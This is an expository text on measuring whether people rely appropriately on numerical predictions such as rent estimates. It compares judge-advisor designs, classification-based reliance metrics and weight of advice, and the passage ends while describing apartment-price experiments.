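# Measuring Whether People Rely Appropriately on Numerical Predictions

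## Numerical predictions, trust and reliance

Researchers in human–computer interaction and the psychology of judgement study how people rely on numerical predictions. A statistical model predicts a quantity, such as a rent, a repair cost or next month's sales, and a person who has seen the prediction must then commit to a number. That person may copy the prediction, ignore it, or choose a number between it and what they would have guessed without it. Researchers study which response people choose, whether it serves them well, and whether information about the prediction's uncertainty helps.

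### What a regression model predicts

A regression model outputs a number on a continuous scale, while a classification model outputs a category such as "fraud" or "not fraud". Linear regression, the simplest regression model, multiplies each feature of a case by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. In *When Does Uncertainty Matter?*, McGrath, Mehta and colleagues (2020) fitted a linear regression to the listings of 75 apartments in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Their model predicted monthly rent from floor area and number of bedrooms.

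Two apartments can have the same area and number of bedrooms but rent for different amounts because one overlooks a garden and the other a bus depot. A model that uses only area and bedrooms predicts the same rent for both, so it must be wrong about at least one. Adding features reduces these errors but doesn't eliminate them. *The Munich Rent Advisor* describes an edition of the city's official rent guide for which statisticians built a model from about 7,000 interviews. The model's estimates were still imprecise by about 10 percent of the estimated rent on average, and by more for rare kinds of flat, such as very small or very old ones. For an estimated rent of $2,800, 10 percent is $280 in either direction.

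A rent prediction that matches the true rent to the dollar is therefore mostly luck. The error in such predictions is a matter of degree, so a user who suspects that one is somewhat too high can move only part of the way from their own estimate toward it, which is not possible with a yes-or-no answer.

### A rental example

Suppose a user wants to estimate the monthly rent of an apartment. From the listing alone, they guess $2,400. They then see a model's prediction of $2,800 and revise their guess to $2,500. The apartment actually rents for $2,700. We can describe this example with four symbols.

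| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| u1 | initial estimate, before the user sees the prediction | $2,400 |
| m | model prediction | $2,800 |
| u2 | final estimate, after the user has seen the prediction | $2,500 |
| y | true value | $2,700 |

The user's first guess was $300 too low and their final estimate was $200 too low, so the prediction helped. But the model was off by only $100, so the user would have been more accurate if they had copied its prediction.

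### Trust and reliance

None of the four numbers measures what the user thought of the model. A user who found the model impressive might still have been reluctant to follow its prediction for this apartment, and one who thought it worthless might have raised their guess to be polite to the experimenter.

The usual distinction between trust and reliance comes from research on automation in aircraft, ships and factories. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See define trust as an attitude: the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour. Lee and See use a model from social psychology to connect the two, in which beliefs about the machine influence trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and the intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow. Circumstances often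 prevent this last step. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on.

People can also rely on predictions they don't trust. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a bank customer who does not trust the advisor but decides that following the advice is still the best option. People may also rely on a system for reasons that have little to do with its quality, such as saving time and reducing workload (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*). For example, a letting agent who has to price forty apartments in a morning may copy every prediction without trusting any of them.

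In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' scores on a trust questionnaire correlated at 0.425 with their tendency to follow an AI system's recommendations, which means the scores accounted for only about 18 percent of the variation in behaviour. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports much stronger correlations, of 0.50 to 0.78 between users' trust and their acceptance of advice beyond what it merited, and of −0.74 to −0.90 between trust and their neglect of good advice. The two results are closer than they look, because the second study sorted interactions into bins by trust level and correlated the bin averages, and averaging removes much of the variation between individual decisions. Trust can therefore predict users' average behaviour quite well and still be a poor guide to how one user will respond to a single prediction.

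Researchers measure trust by asking people about it, and reliance by observing what people do with the prediction. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) notes that reviews of the field caution against using self-reported trust as a stand-in for changes in people's decisions.

### When reliance is appropriate

Knowing how much a person relied on a prediction is not enough to judge whether that reliance was appropriate. Lee and See give examples of people relying on automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the potential benefit. The older literature calls these failures misuse and disuse. Studies of AI advice mostly call them over-reliance and under-reliance,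 meaning that a person follows a prediction more or less than they should.

Appropriate reliance lies between them, where the user follows the prediction as much as is warranted, judged against a stated benchmark. The definition needs the benchmark because the same result can meet one standard and fail another. In the rental example, the user's error fell from $300 to $200, which is enough if the final estimate only has to beat the initial one, but not if the user has to do at least as well as the model alone.

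Most existing definitions of appropriate reliance do not apply directly to numerical predictions. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found three competing views of what appropriate reliance is, all of which classify both the advice and the user's decisions as correct or incorrect. A prediction of $2,800 for an apartment that rents for $2,700 is hard to classify this way. Lee and See had already acknowledged that reliance is "often a more graded process" than the on-or-off choice they used to keep their discussion manageable, and reliance on numerical predictions is normally graded.

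### The judge-advisor system

If reliance is behaviour, an experimenter needs a way to observe what the prediction changed. Psychologists who study advice between people developed one before machine predictions became a common subject. Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025), in *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*, trace it to work by Sniezek and Buckley in 1995. One person, the judge, makes an initial estimate, receives a recommendation from an advisor, and then gives a final estimate, which may differ from the first. The judge alone is responsible for the final estimate.

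In the first experiment by Schultze and colleagues, for instance, students estimated the airline distances between European capitals, and the advice consisted of earlier participants' estimates. A control group received no advice but also estimated every distance twice. This matters because people may revise their answer when they get a second chance, even without new information.

The advisor does not have to be a person. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 independent datasets from such experiments. It counts an algorithm's output as advice, and rental prices are among the tasks it covers. Schultze and colleagues summarise the most reliable findings of this research. Judges give more weight to advice when there are signs that it is good, but they still give their own opinion too much weight, a habit known as egocentric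 discounting. Taking advice makes their estimates more accurate, provided that the advisor is well-meaning and independent, because the errors of independent estimates partly cancel. The user in the rental example fits this pattern because they improved their estimate by moving toward the model's prediction but stopped well short of it.

McGrath and colleagues used the procedure to study predictions of apartment rents in Cambridge. Each participant practised on three apartments and learned their true rents. Participants then saw the floor area and number of bedrooms for each of seven more apartments, guessed the rent, saw the model's prediction, and updated their guess with the original still on the screen. Some also saw a graph of the model's uncertainty. Because every participant guessed both before and after seeing the prediction, the researchers could attribute any change in the guess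 to what they had shown in between.

This two-stage design is now standard. Of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 used it and 4 used a one-stage design, with some papers using both. It is also common in recent work on numerical predictions. Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025) used it for house prices in *Balancing the Unknown*. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants made a forecast, saw advice from AI systems, and then made a final forecast.

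### What a single estimate cannot show

In a one-stage design, the user sees the case and the prediction together and gives one estimate. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) used this design in its first two experiments. Participants saw the features of a New York apartment, such as its size and its distance from the subway, and guessed what selling price a linear regression model would predict. They then saw the actual prediction and estimated what the apartment had sold for. The first guess does not count as an initial estimate because it was about the model's prediction. The researchers measured reliance by the deviation, the absolute difference between the participant's estimate and the prediction, |u2 − m|.

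Users who rely on a prediction to very different degrees can produce the same deviation. Three people might all settle on $2,500 after seeing a prediction of $2,800, a deviation of $300. One started from $2,400 and moved up by $100. Another had $2,500 in mind from the beginning and ignored the model. The third would have said $2,000 and moved more than half of the distance to the prediction. A deviation of zero doesn't prove reliance either, since a user who had independently arrived at $2,800 would also produce it. Schemmer and colleagues make the same point about right-or-wrong decisions, where one cannot tell without an initial answer whether a person accepted the advice or already agreed with it.

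A comparison group partly fills the gap. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues included one whose participants priced the apartments without a model. With random assignment, such a group gives a fair estimate of what the other participants would have guessed on average if they had not seen the model. But we can't tell from an average whether a particular user followed the model on the apartments where it was accurate and resisted it where it was not, which is much of what appropriate reliance means.

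### What the first estimate changes

Asking participants for an initial estimate can change the behaviour that the experimenter wants to observe. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues encountered this in their third experiment, which asked for two estimates instead of one. In their earlier one-estimate experiments, participants who could see the model's coefficients were worse than others at correcting its mistakes on apartments with odd layouts. In the third experiment, participants who saw the coefficients corrected these mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments had. The researchers suggest that people who had already priced the apartment themselves were more likely to have noticed what was strange about it.

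Designers of decision aids even use the initial estimate to make people think before they accept a recommendation. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) lists it among the interface features known as "cognitive forcing" designs. *Thinking Twice* (2026) tested a version of the idea on 130 participants who solved brain teasers with ChatGPT. Those who had to attempt an answer before consulting ChatGPT did better than those who could use it from the start. Solving brain teasers is very different from estimating rents, though, and an initial estimate may not always help, because a user who has committed to $2,400 may defend that figure. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes that accountants record their own estimate before they see a language model's output, but leaves open whether this step reduces harmful reliance or reinforces a wrong starting point.

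People also experience the two designs differently. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), a study of X-ray reading, participants who saw the AI's findings from the start rated them as more useful than did participants who first had to make a provisional diagnosis.

A two-stage experiment measures reliance among people who have just committed to a number, but many real users see the model's prediction before they have formed a view. This limits how far the results apply to, for example, a rental website that shows the predicted rent beside the photographs. The two-stage design is still better for judging whether reliance is appropriate. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) gives the main reason: a researcher needs the person's own prediction to work out what the best combination of person and model would have achieved, and to compare the person's actual performance with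 it.

### Three questions for measurement

In the example, the user moved $100 of a possible $400, a quarter of the way from their own estimate to the prediction. Researchers call this share the weight of advice.

**How far should the user have moved?** Moving $300 would have landed exactly on the true rent, but the user did not know the true rent. A fair benchmark can use only what was knowable beforehand, above all how accurate the user and the model tend to be. From this information, one can derive an optimal weight, the weight on the prediction that gives the smallest expected squared error. An experiment can measure how far people moved without showing how far they should have moved. McGrath and colleagues paid a bonus to the participants whose estimates came closest to the "true price", but for the seven test apartments they used the model's own prediction as the true price. Copying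 the model was therefore the best possible answer, and the bonus could not reward anyone for correcting it.

A common addition to a model's single-number prediction is a prediction interval, a range that should contain the true value with a stated probability. A narrow interval around $2,800 might have persuaded the user to go further than $2,500, and a wide one might have kept them near $2,400. Whether either change is an improvement depends on how far the user should have moved for that apartment.

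## Why measures made for right-or-wrong answers fail on numbers

In most experiments on reliance, people answer questions that have one right answer. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, for example, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first on their own and then after seeing an AI system's answer. Researchers measure reliance in such tasks by counting how often people took the advice and how often they should have. These counts can mislead when the answer is a number, such as a rent.

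### Measures for right-or-wrong answers

Suppose a participant judges 16 reviews. At first they agree with the AI on six, and the AI is right about four of those. They disagree on the other ten, where the AI is right about six and the participant about four. After seeing the advice, the participant switches to the AI's answer on three of the six reviews where it is right and on one of the four where it is wrong. They keep their other answers.

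| Measure | Formula | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | final answers that match the advice ÷ all final answers | 10/16 = 63% |
| Switch fraction | answers switched to match the advice ÷ initial disagreements | 4/10 = 40% |
| Over-reliance rate | wrong advice followed ÷ all wrong advice | 3/6 = 50% |
| Under-reliance rate | correct advice rejected ÷ all correct advice | 3/10 = 30% |
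| Relative AI reliance | switches to correct advice ÷ cases where the user was wrong and the advice correct | 3/6 = 50% |
| Relative self-reliance | correct answers kept ÷ cases where the user was correct and the advice wrong | 3/4 = 75% |

*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) defines the agreement rate as how often a person's final answer matches the AI's, and the switch fraction as how often a person who first disagreed with the AI switches to its answer. Neither measures whether the person was right to follow the advice. A person who never looks at the advice can have a high agreement rate because they often reach the same answer as the AI. The switch fraction avoids this problem, but someone who switches only when the AI is wrong can have the same switch fraction as someone who switches only when it is right.

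The over-reliance and under-reliance rates take correctness into account, but they include cases where the user and the AI already agreed. The participant in the example "followed" wrong advice on three reviews, but had already made the same mistake on two of them before seeing the advice. Definitions also vary, so two papers can report different over-reliance rates for the same behaviour. Raees and Papangelis, for example, give formulas for both rates that divide by the number of initial disagreements.

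Schemmer and colleagues proposed the last two measures in the table to solve the overlap problem. These measures count only cases where only the user or only the AI was right at first. Relative AI reliance is the share of the user's mistakes that they corrected by taking good advice. Relative self-reliance is the share of the user's correct answers that they kept despite bad advice. A user who scores 1 on both told good advice from bad every time.

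In the hotel experiment, some participants also saw which words had influenced the AI's verdict. Their relative AI reliance was 39 percent, compared with 30 percent for participants who saw only the verdict. Relative self-reliance was about the same in both groups, at 69 and 72 percent. If the highlighted words had simply made people follow the AI more often, relative self-reliance should have fallen noticeably. Neither group met Schemmer and colleagues' standard for appropriate reliance, which requires the person and the AI together to be more accurate than either alone.

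To calculate these measures, a researcher has to decide whether the advice was correct and whether the participant accepted it. This is easy for hotel reviews. If the participant says "genuine" and the AI says "fake", one of them must be right, and the participant's final answer must match one of the two.

Researchers have rarely tried these measures on anything other than right-or-wrong answers. Of the 22 experiments in the April 2026 review by Raees and Papangelis, 14 used decisions with two options, 10 used decisions with more than two categories, and some used both. Only one, a 2023 study of medical decisions by Cabitza and colleagues, asked for a numerical value, and it also used the other two kinds of decision. Raees and Papangelis list this focus on classification among the gaps in the research.

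The studies also differ in which of the review's three views of appropriate reliance they use. Ten use what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, in which people should follow correct advice and reject incorrect advice. Another ten use what the review calls the appropriateness view, which is the approach of Schemmer and colleagues. The remaining two use the dominance view, which Cabitza and colleagues introduced to capture whether the technology's influence on a decision is helpful or harmful.

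The same case can be classified differently under these views. Suppose a user and an AI both mistake a fake review for a genuine one, and the user sticks with that answer. Raees and Papangelis list this as over-reliance under the traditional view and "detrimental reliance" under the dominance view, while the appropriateness view excludes it. If the user is wrong at first and switches to correct advice, this is appropriate reliance under the traditional view and "beneficial over-reliance" under the dominance view. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) gives the same conflicting labels.

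### Following more without judging better

A score for appropriate reliance can also improve without people getting better at telling good advice from bad. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. An AI system gave an overall verdict on each car based on its photographs and technical specifications. Some participants saw only this verdict. Others also saw written explanations, separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, or both. The researchers chose the listings so that the overall verdict was right for exactly 75 percent of them.

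They measured appropriate reliance by the share of final decisions that were correct. It rose from 61.8 percent among participants who saw only the overall verdict to 66.9 percent among those who also saw the separate verdicts and explanations. The gain came from participants following correct advice more often, in 77.4 percent of cases instead of 67.8 percent. They overrode wrong advice less often, in 35.4 percent of cases instead of 43.8 percent. That fall could be due to chance, since only a quarter of the cases involved wrong advice, but there was no sign of the rise that better judgement would have produced.

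The AI was right three times out of four, so following it more often was bound to raise the score. A participant who copied every verdict without looking at the cars would have scored 75 percent, higher than any of the four groups.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, derived a formula for this effect. Suppose an AI is right with probability p, and a person who cannot tell good advice from bad follows a share A of its recommendations. Their expected accuracy is

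A × p + (1 − A) × (1 − p).

The first term covers the advice people follow, which is right with probability p. The second covers the advice they reject. With only two options, rejecting wrong advice always gives the right answer, so these rejections are right with probability 1 − p.

When p is 75 percent, each extra percentage point of adherence adds half a point of accuracy. In the car study, participants who saw only the overall verdict followed it 64.9 percent of the time, and those who saw everything followed it 74.1 percent of the time. This 9.2-point increase should raise accuracy by 4.6 points even if people choose blindly which advice to follow. Accuracy rose by 5.1 points. Both groups did between 4 and 5 points better than blind choice, so participants had some ability to spot bad advice, but the extra information barely changed that ability.

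Seeing the separate verdicts agree swayed participants most, making them more likely to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong, even though it was no more accurate for these cars than for the others.

The formula does not work for numerical predictions because rejecting a bad rent prediction does not produce a correct rent. The user is left with their own estimate, which may be even worse. Schoeffer and colleagues acknowledge that their framework assumes a choice between two options. They leave regression to future work and give the example of a bank employee deciding how large a loan to offer.

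Although car prices are numbers, Mishra and colleagues had participants judge them as either "reasonable" or "overpriced". A participant who thought a car slightly too expensive and one who thought it worth half the asking price would both have answered "overpriced". The researchers name this as a limitation because price estimates could have shown how much the advice changed people's opinions.

### What breaks when the answer is a number

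In the rental example, the user first guessed $2,400, saw a prediction of $2,800 and settled on $2,500. Since $2,500 is not exactly $2,800, the answer does not count as agreement or as a switch. Staying at $2,400 or moving to $2,795 would have received the same score. On numerical tasks, the agreement rate and the switch fraction therefore measure little more than how often people copy the prediction exactly.

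Numerical predictions also have no natural cutoff between correct and incorrect. The model was off by $100, or 3.7 percent of the true rent. A researcher has to choose a tolerance, the largest error that still counts as correct. The prediction is correct with a tolerance of 5 percent but incorrect with a tolerance of 3 percent. The tolerance also determines whether the user's own estimates are correct, so changing it can change whether the user is judged to have relied appropriately on the model.

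| Tolerance | Initial estimate (off by $300) | Prediction (off by $100) | Final estimate (off by $200) | Traditional view | Schemmer and colleagues' measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% ($81) | wrong | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | not counted |
| 5% ($135) | wrong | correct | wrong | under-reliance | under-reliance |
| 10% ($270) | wrong | correct | correct | appropriate | correct AI reliance |
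| 12% ($324) | correct | correct | correct | appropriate | not counted |

The user did the same thing in all four rows. The label in the first row is especially strange, because a user who moved only a quarter of the way toward a fairly good prediction is labeled as relying on it too much. Under the traditional view, this label applies whenever the advice and the final answer are both wrong. This makes sense in a task with two options, where two wrong answers must be the same. But a rent estimate can be wrong by any amount, and the user's was $300 away from the model's.

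A researcher may have a practical reason to choose a particular tolerance. For example, a letting agency might accept errors of up to $150 a month. But the measure would then treat an error of $149 as no worse than an error of $1, and an error of $151 as a failure. The tolerance also affects how much of the data is usable. The model behind the Munich rent guide has an average imprecision of about 10 percent, so its predictions for most flats would probably fall outside a 3 percent tolerance. That would leave few cases of "correct" advice from which to calculate relative AI reliance.

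Even with an agreed tolerance, measures based on acceptance and rejection would not fit the example, because the user moved a quarter of the way toward the prediction, which is neither accepting nor rejecting it. Such measures would suit a task in which users had to choose between their own number and the model's, but this user was free to combine them.

Combining the user's first guess with the model's prediction can also give a more accurate estimate than either one alone. Any final estimate between $2,600 and $2,800 would have been closer to the true rent than both. Moving 75 percent of the way from the guess to the prediction would have given the true rent of $2,700. This can happen whenever the truth lies between the two numbers. With hotel reviews, the final answer has to match either the user's first answer or the AI's, so it can't be more accurate than both.

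Schemmer and colleagues write that their concept can be extended to regression, but they develop it only for classification. They also doubt whether a final answer counts as reliance if it differs from both the user's first answer and the advice. The doubt is reasonable for categories, where a third answer must have come from somewhere else. But if researchers applied it to rents, they would have to discard every user who settled on a figure between their first estimate and the advice.

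### Asking whether the advice was closer

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) adapted Schemmer and colleagues' measure to numbers. They asked whether the advice was better than the participant's own estimate, instead of whether it was correct. This removes the need for a tolerance when judging the advice. In the rental example, the prediction was off by $100 and the user's first guess by $300, so the user should have relied on the prediction. For someone whose first guess was $2,650, which is $50 from the true rent, the same prediction would count as bad advice.

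The researchers recruited 400 people online. Each answered two multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated from photographs how many chickpeas were in one jar (403) and how many jellybeans were in another (856). Participants answered each question alone, saw advice from the language model GPT-4o, and answered again. For the jars, the advised number ranged from far too low to far too high, so that participants received both good and bad advice. They could earn a bonus for estimates within 10 percent of the true count.

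A control group saw the advice with an explanation. The other three groups saw one of the following changes, each meant to discourage blind reliance:

- a disclaimer that reminded participants to verify the information
- coloured highlighting of words to which the model had assigned a low probability
- an "implicit answer", which for the jars meant advice without the last step of the calculation, so that participants had to work out the number themselves

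Bo and colleagues still had to decide what counted as relying on the advice. Their basic definition counts any movement toward it, which they implemented as a cut-off of 1 percent of the distance between the participant's first estimate and the advice. They repeated the analysis with cut-offs of 50 and 99 percent. If the advice was better than the first estimate, moving further than the cut-off counted as appropriate reliance and moving less counted as under-reliance.

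We can apply these rules to the rental example and to two other final estimates that the user might have given.

| Final estimate | Share of the distance moved | Error | Cut-off 1% | Cut-off 50% | Cut-off 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,500 | 25% | $200 | appropriate | under-reliance | under-reliance |
| $2,700 | 75% | $0 | appropriate | appropriate | under-reliance |
| $2,800 | 100% | $100 | appropriate | appropriate | appropriate |

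With the lowest cut-off, the user's actual answer counts as appropriate even though moving three times as far would have given the exact rent. An answer of $2,405 would also count as appropriate, because a move of $5 is just over 1 percent of the distance to the prediction. With the highest cut-off, the correct answer of $2,700 counts as under-reliance, while copying the prediction, which is wrong by $100, counts as appropriate. None of the three cut-offs identifies $2,700 as the best answer.

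The choice of cut-off greatly affected the results of the jar task. Across all four groups, participants relied on the advice in 79.7 percent of trials with the 1 percent cut-off, 60.7 percent with the 50 percent cut-off and 32.7 percent with the 99 percent cut-off. The control group's scores changed just as much.

| Cut-off | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91% | 15% |
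| 50% | 80% | 39% |
| 99% | 47% | 68% |

With the lowest cut-off, people in the control group over-relied on 85 percent of bad advice and under-relied on 9 percent of good advice. With the highest cut-off, they over-relied on 32 percent of bad advice and under-relied on 53 percent of good advice. A researcher who used only one cut-off could conclude from the same answers that people follow AI advice far too readily or that they often fail to follow it when they should.

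None of the three changes to the advice clearly improved appropriate reliance on the jar task, whichever cut-off the researchers used, but the disclaimer clearly improved it on the law school questions. Leaving out the final number made people better at resisting bad advice about the jars, with relative self-reliance rising from 15 to 43 percent at the lowest cut-off. But they also made less use of good advice, and relative AI reliance fell from 91 to 67 percent.

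Highlighting uncertain words had no detectable effect on relative AI reliance at the two lower cut-offs, but reduced it from 47 to 30 percent at the highest. A single cut-off would have hidden this difference. Bo and colleagues interpret the drop as hesitation, with people still moving toward the advice but less willing to adopt it completely.

Using a cut-off to sort trials into reliance and non-reliance discards much of what participants did when they moved only part of the way to the advice. In 47 percent of trials, people moved more than 1 percent but no more than 99 percent of the way, which is the difference between the shares for the lowest and highest cut-offs. One defence of the cut-off is that people mostly take or leave advice, and Bo and colleagues did find that participants' movements clustered near no change and full adoption in every group except the one that had to calculate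 the number.

The repair still needs a tolerance, because excluding cases where a participant already agreed with the advice requires deciding how close two numbers must be to count as agreement. The researchers chose 10 percent, in line with the bonus rule, and added a margin of 50 objects in either direction. They got similar results with a stricter limit of 5 percent and no margin, so this choice seems to have mattered much less than the cut-off for reliance.

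Their estimate of the best possible performance has a related problem, because it ignores answers between a participant's first estimate and the advice. Participants' estimates were off by 45.7 percent on average before the advice and 47.0 percent after it, which is unsurprising because much of the advice was bad. Bo and colleagues calculated that the average error would have been 29.0 percent if participants had always submitted either their first estimate or the advice, whichever was closer to the truth. The gap between 47.0 and 29.0 percent shows that people often used the advice poorly, but they could have done even better than 29.0 percent by choosing a number between the two when it was more accurate than both. In the rental example, the same calculation gives a best possible error of $100, although the user could have reached zero by moving 75 percent of the way toward the advice.

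Moving partway toward advice also makes it unclear when relying on worse advice is a mistake. Suppose the apartment had rented for $2,500 instead of $2,700. The $2,800 prediction would then have been off by $300 and the user's first guess by $100, so the advice would have been worse. Yet by moving a quarter of the way toward it, the user would have reached exactly the right rent. Bo and colleagues describe appropriate reliance as correctly judging whether the advice is better or worse than one's own answer, and by that description the user over-relied. They also define over-reliance as following advice without improving one's performance, and by that definition the user relied appropriately. The two descriptions agree when people copy or ignore the advice, but they can conflict when people move partway toward it.

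In this variation, the user had the same listing, made the same first guess and saw the same prediction as before. Only the true rent was different, so a score that compares errors partly measures luck.

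## Measuring how far a user moves toward a prediction

Researchers can keep this kind of luck out of a measurement by ignoring the true value and measuring how far a person moved toward the prediction. They need only the initial estimate, the prediction and the final estimate.

### Deviation, update and weight of advice

The deviation, |u2 − m|, is the distance that remains between the final estimate and the prediction. The update, |u2 − u1|, is the distance that the user moved. The weight of advice compares the user's movement with the full distance from their initial estimate to the prediction:

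weight of advice = (u2 − u1) / (m − u1).

In the rental example, the user started at $2,400, saw a prediction of $2,800 and settled on $2,500. The deviation from the prediction is $300, and the update is $100. The weight of advice is the update divided by the $400 gap between the initial estimate and the prediction, or 0.25. The weight is 0 for a user who keeps their initial estimate, 0.5 for one who settles halfway, and 1 for one who copies the prediction.

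The name makes more sense if we rearrange the formula. Writing w for the weight of advice,

u2 = (1 − w) × u1 + w × m.

The final estimate is a weighted average of the user's own number and the model's. In the example, 0.75 × $2,400 + 0.25 × $2,800 = $2,500.

The next table compares this user with three others who see the same prediction of $2,800.

| Initial estimate | Final estimate | Deviation | Update | Weight of advice |
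|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,400 | $2,500 | $300 | $100 | 0.25 |
| $2,500 | $2,500 | $300 | $0 | 0 |
| $2,000 | $2,500 | $300 | $500 | 0.63 |
| $2,700 | $2,800 | $0 | $100 | 1 |

The first three users, who appeared earlier, all have a deviation of $300. Their updates differ, but the users in the first and last rows have the same update of $100, even though the first moved a quarter of the way to the prediction and the last moved all the way. Only the weight of advice distinguishes all four users.

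Subtracting m from both sides of the weighted average shows how the measures are related:

|u2 − m| = |1 − w| × |m − u1|.

The deviation therefore depends on both the weight the user gave the prediction and how far their initial estimate was from it. In the example, the initial gap was $400 and 75 percent of it remained, so the deviation was $300.

Deviation is still useful for comparing groups. If an experimenter randomly assigns people to see different versions of a model, the groups should disagree with its predictions by about the same amount before seeing them. A lower average deviation in one group then suggests that its members gave the predictions more weight. This reasoning fails if one version of the model changes what people would have guessed on their own, as happened in a pilot study described below.

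Deviation can also be calculated for every user. The weight of advice, however, is undefined when a user's initial estimate equals the prediction and erratic when the two are close, so some researchers prefer statistical alternatives to it.

### Signed and absolute weights

The formula above is the signed form of the weight of advice. Some researchers use an absolute form instead, |u2 − u1| / |m − u1|, which ignores direction. The two forms differ only when someone moves away from the prediction.

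| Final estimate (initial estimate $2,400, prediction $2,800) | Signed weight | Absolute weight |
|---|---|---|
| $2,500 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| $2,300 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| $2,900 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| $2,000 | −1 | 1 |

A user who sees a prediction of $2,800 and lowers their estimate from $2,400 to $2,000 has an absolute weight of 1, the same as a user who copies the prediction, even though the first user did not follow the model. They may have distrusted the model so much that they took its high figure as a reason to go lower, or they may have only then noticed that the apartment was on the fifth floor without a lift.

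The absolute form can also make random changes look like reliance. Suppose a group of users ignore the prediction but reconsider their estimates, and half go up by $100 while half go down by $100. Their average signed weight is correctly 0, but their average absolute weight is 0.25, the same as the user's in the rental example. A control group without advice, like the one Schultze and colleagues used, would reveal these changes.

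*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* uses another convention, which keeps the signed form but replaces negative weights with 0 and weights above 1 with 1. This prevents someone who moves away from the advice from counting as a follower, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. The group that changes its estimates at random would still average 0.125, because the upward changes count and the downward ones become zeros.

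In most experiments, the choice between signed and absolute weights probably has little effect on the average. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (Løhre and Halkjelsvik, 2024) cites an estimate that perhaps fewer than 5 percent of weights fall outside 0 to 1. The choice matters more to a researcher who wants to know whether some people react against a model. Signed weights are safer for that purpose because the researcher can convert them to absolute weights later but can't recover the signs from absolute weights.

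### Typical weights

The average weight of advice was 0.39 (95 percent confidence interval 0.37 to 0.42) in the meta-analysis of 129 judge-advisor datasets with 17,296 participants. A 2006 review had put typical weights at 0.2 to 0.3. The true average may be somewhat below 0.39, because the meta-analysis found signs that studies with low weights were less likely to be published.

Information about the advisor had the clearest effect on how much weight people gave the advice. The average weight was 0.48 when the information suggested good advice, 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.32 when it suggested poor advice. When people knew nothing useful about the advisor, they gave advice a weight of 0.35 on questions with a definite answer, such as the number of coins in a jar, and 0.55 on subjective or uncertain ones, such as stock forecasts. The meta-analysis found no effect of age, gender or culture,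 though very few of its studies included children or people over 65.

A group can have an average weight of 0.39 even if no one in it moves 39 percent of the way toward the advice. This would happen if 61 percent of people ignored the advice and 39 percent copied it. Løhre and Halkjelsvik point out that weights often cluster around 0, 0.5 and 1, because some people keep their own number, some split the difference and some adopt the advice. A researcher who wants to describe how people use a model should therefore report the distribution of weights as well as the mean.

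Most of these experiments used low stakes and questions that participants had little reason to care about. Løhre and Halkjelsvik studied a setting with more at stake, the Norwegian television game show *Alle mot 1* ("All against 1"). Contestants estimated quantities such as how many metres a cow walks in 24 hours, and could win up to 100,000 kroner (about $10,000). At three points of their choosing, they could ask for another estimate from family or friends, from celebrities in the studio, or from viewers in their home town. Across 147 estimates with advice, contestants gave the advice an average weight of 0.58.

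The higher stakes may have made contestants more willing to listen, but the show differed from a laboratory in other ways. Contestants asked for the advice themselves, often received it face to face from people they knew, and answered in front of a television audience. The questions were also unusually hard. Since the researchers could only observe the show, they could not separate the effects of these differences.

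Weights for advice from computers vary about as much as weights for advice from people. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* reports an average weight of 0.41 for a participant's personal AI system and 0.44 for a human expert. In a 2022 study that Løhre and Halkjelsvik describe, general practitioners estimated the probability that hypothetical patients had cancer and gave a risk algorithm's output a weight of 0.54. The user in the rental example gave the model a weight of 0.25, which is lower than the average in any of these studies.

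### The apartment-price experiments

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used both deviation and weight of advice in four experiments on apartment prices, with 3,800 participants in total. They tested whether people use a model better when it is simple and they can see how it works. Many researchers assume that such a model helps people follow good predictions and notice bad ones. The team registered its hypotheses publicly before collecting data, so it could not fit them to the results.

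In the first experiment, 1,250 participants recruited online in the United States estimated the selling prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York. All participants saw the same eight features of each apartment, such as its floor area, maintenance fee and numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. The researchers randomly assigned most participants to one of four versions of a linear regression model. The model used either two features or all eight, and participants saw either its coefficients or only its prediction. A fifth group had no model.

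The two-feature model was simple enough to calculate by hand:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

For a one-bathroom apartment of 925 square feet, this gives $350,000 + $925,000 − $260,000, or $1,015,000. The researchers gave the eight-feature model the same coefficients for bathrooms and floor area, rounded all predictions to the nearest $100,000, and chose ordinary apartments for which the two models' rounded predictions were identical. Any difference between the groups therefore had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

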